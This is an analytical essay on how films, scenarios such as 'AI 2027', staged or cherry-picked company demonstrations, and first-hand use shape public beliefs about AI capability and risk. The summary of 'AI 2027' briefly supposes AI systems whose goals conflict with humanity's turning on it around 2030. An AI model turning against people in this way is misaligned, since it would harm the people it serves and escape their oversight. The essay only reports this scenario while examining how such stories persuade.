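People get many of their images of dangerous AI from films. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey in which 58% of people said they got information about AI from films, television and social media. It also cites a 2016 poll in which only 19% of people had seen none of the films on a list that included *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. Other surveys have found that how much science fiction people watch predicts their attitudes toward AI. But people choose what to watch, so the films may not have caused those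 attitudes.

The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter published an experiment in 2018 on attitudes to autonomous weapons, which can attack without a human making the decision. Opponents of the campaigners for a ban, who call these weapons "killer robots", accuse them of using science fiction to frighten the public. To test this accusation, Young and Carpenter explained on the website Good Authority, they asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans what they thought of the weapons and which of a list of popular films and series they had seen. Half of the sample got the questions about films first, to remind them of what they had seen.

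Neither asking about films first nor calling the weapons "killer robots" made a significant difference to opinion overall. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the gap was larger when the film questions came first, but only among the most devoted fans.

If the reminder works through memory, it should work best on people with many films to remember, so the result for fans makes sense. But fans are a small group, and researchers who examine several groups can find a difference in one by chance.

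Carpenter had found in an earlier survey that the name "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" did not change support for a ban either. Carpenter thinks this is because people find the weapons frightening under any name. Few respondents mentioned science fiction when giving reasons in their own words, which supports this explanation.

Another possibility is that the films had shaped people's views years earlier. Reminding someone of *The Terminator* can't show what they would have thought if they had never seen it.

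*It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments on dystopian fiction, none of it about AI. The stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence, but did not reduce their trust in politics. Fiction may therefore change which responses to a danger people find acceptable, and surveys that ask only how likely the danger is would not detect this. Fiction could also affect a few powerful viewers, such as the presidents whom certain films reportedly moved, even if it has little effect on the public on average.

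### Plain arguments and campaign messages

For comparison, AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans that used an argument with no story in it. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or leave humanity largely powerless, read a short argument for worrying about this, and then estimated the probability again. In the main poll, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same one. The average rose by about 1.3%.

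The design of the polls affected people's estimates at least as much as the arguments did. In the first poll, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. When the researchers removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. People also gave much lower probabilities when they had to pick from a set of ranges than when they typed a number or moved a slider.

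One of the eleven arguments was a dummy, merely that AI might contribute a great deal to making music, yet people rated it the third most compelling. The argument that experts take extinction seriously did worst at raising estimates. A reader of the results suggested that this was because it included a figure of 5%, and people with higher estimates had moved toward it. Because answers were this unstable, a shift of a point or two after a vivid story would be very weak evidence that the story had an effect.

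*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Messages about inequality and mental health did worse than those about weapons of mass destruction, and messages about existential risk came last.

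Trippenbach and colleagues, who want to build public support for regulation, explain this partly by the availability heuristic. People can easily picture a lost job or a child in danger, and focus group participants kept returning to two teenagers who had died by suicide after using chatbots. Human extinction has no such example, and people may also avoid thinking about it because it reminds them of their own deaths.

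Vividness alone did not make a message succeed, though. One mental health message was a very short story about someone who found AI a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. It did so badly that it lowered the average for its whole theme.

The method also only compares messages with one another. The lowest-ranked of six messages can still persuade people, and someone who finds it weak may think extinction quite likely. The result is therefore compatible with the increase in concern that Hoes and Gilardi found.

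### A before-and-after survey at Harvard

On March 11, 2026, about 180 people attended an event at Harvard University about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns of extinction from AI. He spoke for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end.

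In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared the survey answers that 89 people gave both before and after the event. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, assuming that AI companies carried on largely unimpeded.

The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, which makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and the researchers counted each answer as the midpoint of its range. When enough people moved from the 40–60% range to the next one, the median jumped by 20 points. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their answer, 6 lowered it and 54 kept it the same.

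The change depended on how much people said they had already heard about the subject:

| Prior familiarity | People | Average change in estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | −4 points |

(One more person had heard nothing at all, and only two of the ten experts changed their answer.)

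Good arguments from the speakers would produce roughly this pattern, because someone who already knows an argument learns nothing from hearing it again. The pattern would also appear if newcomers overreacted to a persuasive evening, so it can't distinguish learning from overreaction. The survey asked about familiarity only after the event, so the event may have affected those answers too.

The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Their median estimate before it began was 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. The size of the change is therefore weak evidence of how the general public would respond.

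The study also had no control group, such as an audience that answered the same questions before and after a talk on something else. The event lasted about an hour, so something about the evening, rather than outside news, probably caused the rise. It could have been the arguments, the company of other worried people or a wish to agree with the speaker, who was also one of the researchers. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second. If unconvinced people were more likely to skip the second survey, the true average change was smaller.

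### Why a detailed scenario can feel likelier

In April 2025, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the next few years. In it, AI programs become good enough at coding in 2027 to speed up AI research, and by early 2028 they far surpass humans. China steals the leading American AI, and the two countries race each other and cut corners on safety. By about 2029, machines do most of the economy's work. If their goals conflict with ours, they could turn on humanity as early as 2030.

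Every detail in a story like this makes it less likely that the whole story will come true. For any two events A and B:

probability of A and B = probability of A × probability of B if A happens

The last term can't be more than 1, so A and B together can't be more likely than A alone. Suppose a reader splits the story into six steps and gives each one an 80% chance if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all six is 26%. Adding a seventh step with the same chance lowers it to 21%, even if that step sounds sensible.

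People often think a scenario is more likely when it includes more detail. Tversky and Kahneman described a woman named Linda, who had been a politically active student concerned about discrimination. Most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. That can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. But the added detail fits Linda's description, so it makes the scenario more convincing.

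Tversky and Kahneman found the same error among professional forecasters in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance of both that break and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group gave the higher probability. A break in relations is hard to picture on its own, and the invasion supplies a reason for it.

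In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus compares the story to the Linda problem and complains that it gives no probabilities for other scenarios. He still admires the writing: "As an exercise in rendering things vivid it is masterful."

However, a detailed scenario can justify a higher probability for a broader outcome. An AI takeover could happen as *AI 2027* describes or in many other ways. Someone who had put the chance of any takeover at 2% because they couldn't see how one would happen might sensibly raise that estimate after reading about one workable route. It would be a mistake, though, to give that route a 10% chance and a takeover of any kind only 5%.

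Stories can also lead readers to expect events too soon. Suppose that ten different problems could each delay AI progress, and that each has an independent 10% chance of occurring. A writer who always picks the most likely next step will leave out all ten, even though the chance that at least one occurs is about 65%. Psychologists have found a similar error, called the planning fallacy, in which people underestimate how long their own projects will take.

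*AI 2027* describes faster progress than most of its team expected, which a reader who remembers only the title won't know. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who helped to write and publicize the story, explained that Kokotajlo's median date for AI's rapid self-improvement had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the project. Others on the team had later dates. They kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggested treating the story as an 80th-percentile fast case, meaning that progress would probably be slower. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* adds that nobody associated with the story was more than 95% sure of transformative AI even within twenty years.

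Alexander said the team wrote in such detail hoping to make a timeline of three to five years "feel plausible", or at least to get people to say specifically why they disagreed. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt quotes Alexander's hope that critics would be provoked to "write their own thing", and then offers much slower predictions. Kokotajlo complained on the Lawfare podcast that very few people think about superintelligence through concrete stories.

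Using a story to make a date feel plausible is risky, because good writing can do this even when there is little evidence for the date. But if readers had dismissed the possibility only because they couldn't picture it, the story may have corrected that neglect. Using a story to invite specific disagreement is easier to defend, since critics have nothing to check in a vague warning.

Nobody seems to have run an experiment in which randomly chosen people read *AI 2027* itself. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that it persuades few members of the public, because people underestimate exponential growth and so find the story unrealistic, but they did not test this.

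*conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes an experiment in which about half of the 42 participants first imagined being the American president and learning that China had made an AI breakthrough. All 42 then estimated the chances of cooperation between the two countries. Imagining the scenario may have made cooperation seem more likely, but so few people took part that the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

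*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) comes closest to testing the effect of *AI 2027* on readers. Field surveyed 111 AI experts and gave each one of four passages at random. One passage was from *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of very fast AI progress in the near future. Another, for comparison, was a magazine article about AI that did not mention catastrophe. Before and after reading, the experts rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated".

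Concern rose slightly, but the passages had no statistically significant effect. The vivid one drew much the same response as the magazine article. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each passage, so Field could have missed a moderate effect. Experts may also be unusually hard to sway with a story. One dismissed a passage as "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Investors may be easier to sway, since another AI scenario shifted share prices.

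## Staged, edited and selected AI demonstrations

Unlike a scenario, a company's demonstration is supposed to show something that really happened. How much it proves depends on how the company made it. The company can stage the demonstration by arranging conditions so that the system seems to have abilities it lacks, or edit the recording so that the system seems faster or more independent than it was. Sometimes a hidden person operates the machine. Even without doing any of this, a company can run the system many times and publish only the best attempt.

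### Tesla's self-driving video

In October 2016, Tesla released a video of one of its cars apparently driving itself from a house in Menlo Park, California, to the company's headquarters in Palo Alto. Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, promoted the video with the words "Tesla drives itself".

In July 2022, Ashok Elluswamy, director of software for Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system, testified in a lawsuit about how the company made its video promoting self-driving. According to KSL's *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies*, a Reuters report, the car followed a predetermined route using 3D mapping. Drivers had to take control during test runs, and a car trying to park itself with nobody inside hit a fence in Tesla's parking lot. The finished video showed the car stopping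 at red lights and setting off at green ones, which Autopilot could not do at the time.

The video was much weaker evidence of general self-driving than it appeared to be. A car that could drive itself almost anywhere would easily produce it, but so would a car that could manage only one mapped route, if its makers kept trying until it completed the drive.

Elluswamy said Tesla meant to portray "what was possible to build into the system" rather than what customers could buy. But The Drive points out that Tesla's opening disclaimer described Autopilot only in the present tense.

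The New York Times, citing anonymous sources, had reported the mapping and the crash in 2021, about five years after the video came out. Elluswamy testified in a lawsuit over the death of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer who crashed in 2018 while using Autopilot. Federal investigators blamed Huang's distraction and Autopilot's limitations, so the case doesn't show that the video made Huang trust the car too much.

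### Google's Gemini video

On December 6, 2023, Google introduced its AI model Gemini with a video in which a person talks to it while drawing, handling objects and performing tricks. Gemini seems to watch, listen and answer in real time, but the BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* reports that the company confirmed it had given Gemini still images and typed prompts.

At one point in the demo, Gemini appears to follow a ball hidden under one of three moving cups. *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), Google's own account of the prompts, describes an easier task. Google told Gemini where the ball started and gave it two worked examples, each showing a swap in images and stating the ball's new position in words. Gemini then had to identify a third swap from images and work out where the ball was. It got this right, but Chen admits that it sometimes failed when someone swapped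 the two empty cups.

In another scene, the person puts down a world map and asks for a game idea. Gemini appears to invent a game in which it gives clues about a country and the player points to it. Google had given Gemini the rules, along with examples of a right and a wrong answer.

Google disclosed its method in Chen's account, published the same day as the video, but few casual viewers would have looked for it. The law firm Kelley Drye describes an opening caption, which said that Google had shortened sequences, and a longer notice that viewers could read by clicking "more" under the video. The longer notice said that Google had also cut the delays and shortened Gemini's answers, and it linked to the full explanation. Neither notice mentioned still images or typed prompts.

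Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, defended the video as "completely real" because the prompts and responses were real, according to Fortune (2023). Gemini's answers did show that it could reason about images, but her defense doesn't cover the impression that it could follow live video and conversation. The BBC judged that, without the editing, Gemini's abilities were very similar to those of GPT-4, which OpenAI already offered. The video made Google appear to have moved well ahead when viewers should have concluded that it was catching up.

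### Robots with human operators

At a Tesla event in October 2024, humanoid robots called Optimus served drinks, danced and chatted with guests. Musk said Optimus would "basically do anything you want". Axios' *Tesla Optimus humanoid robot needed human help at AI event* (2024) reports that Milan Kovac, a Tesla engineer, acknowledged the robots were "human assisted to some extent". Benzinga, citing Bloomberg, adds that employees remotely oversaw the robots' interactions with guests, though the robots walked on their own using AI. Guests could have found out about the human help by asking, as the robot tending the bar tells a guest in one clip that a human is assisting it.

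The NESS's *Tesla Demonstrated its Optimus Robot* (2024) distinguishes robots that follow a fixed program, robots that act autonomously and robots that a person controls remotely. All three can look the same on film. Adam Jonas, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, concluded that the event mainly demonstrated "degrees of freedom and agility" (how the robots' bodies could move) and showed no significant new progress. This seems right, because a remote-controlled robot pouring a drink provides evidence about its hands but hardly any about its AI.

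People may find this distinction hard to keep in mind when the machine has a face and arms. In Ars Technica's *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026), the roboticist Jonathan Hurst says that a robot arm doing a dance move may just look cool, but when a humanoid does the same move, people assume more about its abilities.

Fortune (2025) reported that in October 2025 Musk replied to a post showing Optimus practicing martial arts, writing that its movements were "AI, not tele-operated". The reply is useful, but it doesn't show how many attempts Tesla filmed.

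### Choosing the best attempt

Suppose a robot folds a shirt correctly with probability p on each attempt, and its maker films n attempts. The chance that they all fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success to publish is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

A robot that succeeds only 10% of the time has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, so its maker will probably have a clip of a success to show.

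Now suppose a viewer wants to know whether the robot succeeds 10% or 50% of the time. If its maker films a single attempt and publishes the result whatever happens, a success favors the better robot by 5 to 1. If the maker films more attempts and publishes only a success, the clip is weaker evidence:

| Attempts filmed | Chance of a clip if p = 10% | Chance of a clip if p = 50% | Likelihood ratio |
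|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| 3 | 27% | 88% | 3.2 |
| 5 | 41% | 97% | 2.4 |
| 10 | 65% | 99.9% | 1.5 |
| 20 | 88% | almost 100% | 1.14 |

The clip looks the same no matter how many attempts it took, so a viewer who doesn't know the number has to guess it. Someone who thinks 1 and 20 attempts are equally likely should use a ratio of about 1.5. The table's ratios also hold only if each attempt is independent. A robot that can't recognize a shirt at all will fail however often it tries, so if that is a possibility, a success after many attempts would be stronger evidence than the table suggests.

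In 2024, the production team Shy Kids made *Air Head*, a short film about a man with a balloon for a head, with early access to Sora, OpenAI's video generator. In fxguide's *Actually using SORA* (2024), Patrick Cederberg of Shy Kids compares getting the right action out of Sora to playing a slot machine, and guesses that the team generated 300 times as much footage as it used. Companies' partners rarely estimate how much they left out. His guess is probably too high, because the film used about 90 seconds of footage, and 300 times that is seven and a half hours, or at least 1,350 clips of 20 seconds, while Cederberg also spoke of "hundreds" of clips. Even so, the team probably discarded nearly everything Sora made. They also recolored the balloon, removed faces that Sora had drawn on it and corrected the speed of many shots.

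OpenAI told viewers that the artists had edited their films and could modify what Sora generated. Filmmakers also normally select footage. Viewers would be wrong to conclude from *Air Head* that anyone could get such a film by typing a request.

Companies also choose which task to show and how to describe it. In 2024, the startup Cognition presented Devin as "the first AI software engineer". The Pragmatic Engineer's *Is the "AI developer" a threat to jobs* quotes its claim that Devin had "even completed real jobs on Upwork", a website for freelancers. A month later, 80 Level reported that the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs had accused Cognition of lying about a job shown in its promotional video. The channel's host argued that the customer had asked for setup instructions, but Devin wrote code instead. Devin also appeared to be repairing errors in someone else's project, but some of the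 files it repaired weren't in that project. The host inferred that Devin had created those files and was fixing its own mistakes.

TweakTown's *World's 'first AI software engineer' fails 85% of its assigned tasks* reports a later test in which Devin completed 15% of its tasks. At that rate, a company that tried 20 tasks would have a 96% chance of completing at least one that it could film. Nobody outside Cognition knows how many tasks the company tried. The test may also have used harder tasks than a typical customer would set.

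Test scores can involve the same kind of selection. On the website Chatbot Arena, people vote for the better of two answers from anonymous AI models, and the site uses the votes to score each model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let some companies privately test many model versions and publish only the best result, and that Meta had tested 27 versions shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models.

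Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model to see whether luck alone could raise a score. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. If these were the usual 95% margins, the best of 27 identical models with margins that wide would score about 20 points too high on average. The researchers couldn't see the scores of Meta's private versions, so they don't know how much Meta gained. Several of them worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

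### Failures that go viral

In August 2026, a Chinese robot training for a competition slammed into a wall, fell on its back and gave off a shower of sparks. Landymore (2026) reported on the clip in *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen*. Viewers could not tell from the clip how often the robot crashed.

The formula also applies to failures. Suppose one robot falls in 1% of its runs and another falls in 20%. A fall in a single run chosen in advance favors the clumsier robot by 20 to 1. But if someone films 100 runs of one of them and posts only a fall, the clip favors the clumsier robot by only 1.6 to 1, because the better robot has a 63% chance of falling at least once. With 1,000 runs, a viewer can learn almost nothing from a clip of a fall about which robot it shows.

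The AI failures people see often come from a much larger pool than the successes. A company might film a few hundred attempts, but every user of a popular chatbot can post its worst answer. If a chatbot gives 10 million answers a day and one in 100,000 is absurd, it produces 100 absurd answers a day. Making it ten times more reliable would still leave 10 a day, enough for people to keep posting them on social media. People who judge chatbots by these posts could miss a large improvement, and so neglect a technology that had become more useful or more dangerous.

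### Beliefs after a demonstration is exposed

A misleading demonstration would do only brief harm if people forgot it once someone exposed it. Researchers don't seem to have tested whether people do forget exposed AI demonstrations, but they have tested this with deepfakes, videos that use AI to make someone appear to say or do something they didn't.

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments. In the second, people watched a deepfake of a fictional official admitting to taking a bribe, then rated the official's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty). The average rating was 2.14 among people who saw the deepfake without a warning and 0.62 among those told beforehand that it was fake. It was −0.29 in a comparison group, who saw a version in which noise hid the confession.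 The warning therefore removed a little over 60% of the video's effect.

Some people didn't believe the warning. But across the three experiments, 45% to 54% of those who received a warning and said they thought the video was fake still used its content to judge the person guilty. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that some may have treated the whole thing as a story and judged the character in it, as people do with a murderer in a film. The warnings also came before the video, while a company's trick usually comes to light after people have seen the demonstration and perhaps told their friends.

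A stage performance is a closer analogy to an AI demonstration. *Conjuring cognition*, a review of teaching with magic tricks, describes an experiment in which a magician performed seemingly psychic feats for students. Around a third of those who had been told they would definitely see a magician still decided the performer was psychic.

An AI demonstration can still provide some evidence after it is exposed as misleading, though. Google's edited video contained real answers from Gemini, whereas the deepfake was no evidence about the official's guilt. An exposure is also a memorable event, and people can overreact to it. After the accusations against Devin, 80 Level suggested that software engineers could "breathe freely for a little longer", but one misleading video is weak evidence about how soon programs could do engineers' work.

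### What regulators have done

The National Advertising Division, an American advertising watchdog, opened an inquiry into whether the Gemini video accurately showed how the model responded to speech and video, and how quickly. According to BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini* (2024), Google agreed to remove the video from search results but kept it available with the explanation of how it was made. The watchdog never ruled on whether the video was misleading. It announced the agreement in September 2024, nine months after the video's release.

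After several crashes, some of them fatal, the US Department of Justice began a criminal investigation in 2021 into Tesla's claims that its cars could drive themselves. The 2016 video was still on Tesla's website when Reuters reported Elluswamy's testimony.

Regulators have also acted on written sales claims. In August 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, finalized orders against Cox Media Group and two other firms. The FTC (2026) had accused them of deceiving customers about "Active Listening", a marketing service they advertised as using AI. The firms must pay a total of $930,000. The case doesn't settle how many failed attempts a company may leave out of a video.

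### What a demonstration can prove

Companies can reasonably answer that a demonstration only has to prove that something is possible. One real success shows that the chance of success is above zero, however many attempts it took.

A success that took 20 attempts may fairly represent what customers will get if they can easily recognize a good result. A programmer can ask for 20 versions of a program, run them all through reliable tests and keep one that passes. This doesn't work for a self-driving car that stops at only some red lights, because the passenger can't discard the failed attempts.

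But this defense works only if the system itself did what the viewer saw. The Optimus demonstration showed only that a robot with a human operator could serve drinks. Elluswamy's statement about what was "possible to build" was a prediction, and a rehearsed drive along a mapped route was weak evidence for it.

A viral failure also proves that such a failure is possible. That matters little for a robot that folds shirts, but a lot for a system that controls a power grid, where one failure could be a disaster. Viewers still can't judge the size of the risk without knowing how often the failure happens.

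Companies could make their videos far more informative by disclosing how many attempts they made and how many succeeded. Suppose the maker of the shirt-folding robot published the best of 20 attempts and added that the other 19 had failed. The clip alone favored the better robot by 1.14 to 1, but with that detail the evidence favors the worse robot by about 14,000 to 1. If the company had instead reported that 10 of the 20 attempts succeeded, the evidence would favor the better robot by about 27,000 to 1.

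Viewers would also need to know whether the company had sped up the recording or joined several attempts together, what any human operator did, and whether the engineers had prepared the system for that room or route. Knowing how the company picked the task would help them judge whether the system could do others.

Few robot makers provide even the most basic of these details. For *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), the small independent site Token Runner checked ten videos from six makers in October 2026. Three videos, all from the company Figure, were labeled as showing a robot acting autonomously. One was partly labeled, five had no label, and the site could not check the last. Jeremy Hsu's Ars Technica guide quotes the robotics researcher Dipam Patel's advice to assume that someone is operating a robot remotely unless the company or a research paper explicitly says otherwise. This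 is a sensible default, but a missing label doesn't prove that there was an operator. The robot maker Unitree labeled one video "Fully Autonomous" in September 2026, then launched a new robot the next month without saying whether it was acting autonomously.

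## What using AI tools teaches and mis-teaches

Anyone who distrusts a company's demonstration video can try the system. They choose the tasks and see the failures as well as the successes, so first-hand use should correct some of the errors that demonstrations and news stories cause. It is most useful for judging how well a system does ordinary tasks whose results the user can check. It is much less reliable for judging how often a system fails badly, or even whether it saves time.

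### Rare failures in small samples

In 2004, the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and colleagues compared two ways of learning about a gamble. Some people read a description of the possible payoffs and their probabilities. Others saw two unlabeled buttons, pressed them as often as they liked to see what each one paid, and then chose one to play for real. People who read the descriptions chose as if rare outcomes were more likely than they were, while people who pressed the buttons chose as if rare outcomes were less likely. Psychologists call this the description–experience gap.

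Using AI tools can mislead people partly because they usually stop after a small sample. Suppose a chatbot invents a source in one of every 100 answers. Of the people who ask it 20 questions, 82% will see no invented sources and would think the chatbot safer than it is. The other 18% will see at least one and may conclude that the rate is 5% or more, which is at least five times the true rate.

Recency also contributed, since the outcomes people saw late in their sampling predicted their choices better than early ones. A user who last caught an AI tool inventing a source months ago may therefore give that error little weight.

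News readers and users may therefore make opposite errors. A reader sees absurd answers that other people picked out of millions, while a user sees only their own. (This is an extrapolation, since news stories rarely give the exact probabilities that Hertwig's readers had.)

Personal use reveals almost nothing about the chance of an AI catastrophe. If the yearly risk were constant and either 0.1% or 5%, using a chatbot for ten years without a catastrophe would favor the lower figure by 1.7 to 1, though those years would probably feel much more reassuring than that.

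### METR's trial with programmers

It seems easier to learn from experience whether AI saves time. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a study for METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. They recruited 16 experienced open-source developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

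Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether to allow AI on each task. The developers earned $150 an hour and completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours on average. When they could use AI, they mostly worked in Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of early 2025.

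Tasks took the developers 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a margin of error from 2% to 39% longer. Before starting, they had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were further off, with 34 economists predicting a cut of 39% and 54 machine learning specialists predicting 38%.

The developers could tell long tasks from short ones. Their predictions of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. The researchers calculated the 19% figure from hours the developers had recorded themselves, so the developers' overall impression contradicted their own records.

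Experience may have failed to correct them because nobody did the same task both with and without AI. A developer in the trial completed about 15 tasks, some of which took minutes and others hours. Suppose someone does eight tasks with AI and seven without, and task times typically vary by a factor of two. If AI makes the work 19% slower, there is still about a 31% chance that this person's AI tasks will look quicker on average. The results would typically be only about twice as likely under the true slowdown as under the expected speedup.

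By Bayes' rule, weak evidence should change a belief only a little, so the developers' small change, from 24% to 20%, may have been a fairly reasonable response to what each of them saw. If so, the large error was in their original expectation, and their own experience was too noisy to correct it.

AI may also have made the work feel different. Screen recordings showed that when developers could use AI, they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions, waiting for the AI, reviewing its output and doing nothing visible. Some said that using AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken easier work for faster work. Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence on whether the developers were trading speed for ease.

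The result came from a small group of people working on code they knew extremely well, and the researchers warned against applying it to new projects or unfamiliar code. More practice might have helped, though the researchers saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor.

### Later measurements

The 19% slowdown is out of date. METR (2026) began another experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group.

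METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but two with AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to account for the missing developers and tasks, using assumptions that deliberately favored large benefits, and estimated a speedup of 20%.

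The refusals show how strongly developers now believe in AI, but not whether they are right. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. Their median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question's wording. The speed and value estimates can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard that would have taken a long time by hand but matters little to the project.

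Seven respondents claimed in at least two answers that AI had multiplied the value of their work by ten or more. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change. The sample was also far from representative, as only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. METR's best guess is that they remembered its earlier finding about mistaken impressions and lowered their estimates, which would make their answers more accurate. But METR also considers it possible that they overweighted the finding. A surprising study can be a memorable event too. Someone who quotes the 19% slowdown as a fact about today's AI is relying on a result that is easy to recall but nearly two years old.

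*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes data that the company Faros AI collected on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more, but the time spent reviewing code, the number of bugs per developer and the number of incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than output. Programmers see their own finished code at once, but colleagues may have to review and repair it weeks later. A programmer who correctly judges their own speed could therefore still misjudge the effect on the team.

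The research group Epoch AI studied 7,524 changes made between April 2025 and June 2026 to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. It had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change without AI. By these estimates, people produced more than 24 hours' worth of work on a small but growing share of the days they contributed code. No human timed the work, though, and a large change isn't always valuable.

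*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, which METR researchers published in November 2026, reports a pilot experiment in which participants had eight hours to make a program for training an AI model run faster. The researchers randomly gave each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Because no one worked without AI, the pilot can't show how much AI helps overall, but it suggests that an impression of one model may be a poor guide to the next.

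### Generalizing from a few answers

Nobody can try a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) on every task, so people guess from a few answers what else it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected about 19,000 such guesses across 79 kinds of task. The guesses were consistent enough for a computer program to predict them.

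The AI models did not follow the same patterns, so a more capable model such as GPT-4 could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people chose to give it, especially when mistakes had serious consequences.

A stronger model can be better than a weaker one at every question and still lose its users money, if a few impressive answers lead them to trust it too widely. Suppose a correct answer is worth $1 and a mistake costs $9, so using a model pays only if it is right more than 90% of the time. The weaker model makes obvious errors, so people trust it with just 20 simple questions. It gets 19 right and one wrong, for a gain of $10. The stronger model impresses them, so they give it 100 questions, including hard ones. It gets 88 right and 12 wrong, for a loss of $20.

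The economists Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux found one source of these mistaken guesses. In their experiments, people assumed that tasks humans find hard are also hard for AI. They took failure on a task that is easy for humans as strong evidence that the AI was bad in general, and success on a hard one as strong evidence that it was good.

Judging someone's general ability from a single task works well for people. Suppose 1% of students who are good at calculus fail to count the letters in a word, compared with 20% of students who are bad at it. The weaker students are then 20 times as likely to fail. If the figures for AI models were 10% and 15%, the weaker models would be only 1.5 times as likely to fail. Someone who applies the human ratio to a chatbot will lower their estimate of its ability far too much after a silly mistake, and raise it too much after it passes a law exam.

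Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice. Some of its wrong answers were further than others from what a person would have said, though they were no more informative about the AI's quality. People who received these answers trusted the AI less and were less likely to use it again. A chatbot that seems human may make this error worse by encouraging people to judge it as they would a person.

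Stephanie Tully and colleagues found in 2025 that people who knew less about AI were typically more willing to use it. They did not think AI was more capable or more ethical, but they were more likely to find it magical and to feel awe when it did something that seemed to require human qualities. The difference in willingness was smaller for tasks that didn't seem to require those qualities. Awe can therefore make people eager to use AI without raising their estimate of what it can do, so eagerness alone is weak evidence that someone has fallen for hype.

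### Users and non-users

People who use AI regularly are more optimistic about its effect on society. In a June poll of 1,112 Americans (YouGov, 2025), 51% of those who used AI tools at least weekly expected AI to have a positive effect on society and 27% a negative one. In the whole sample, 26% expected a positive effect and 47% a negative one. Weekly users made up about a third of the public, which implies that about 14% of everyone else expected a positive effect and about 56% a negative one.

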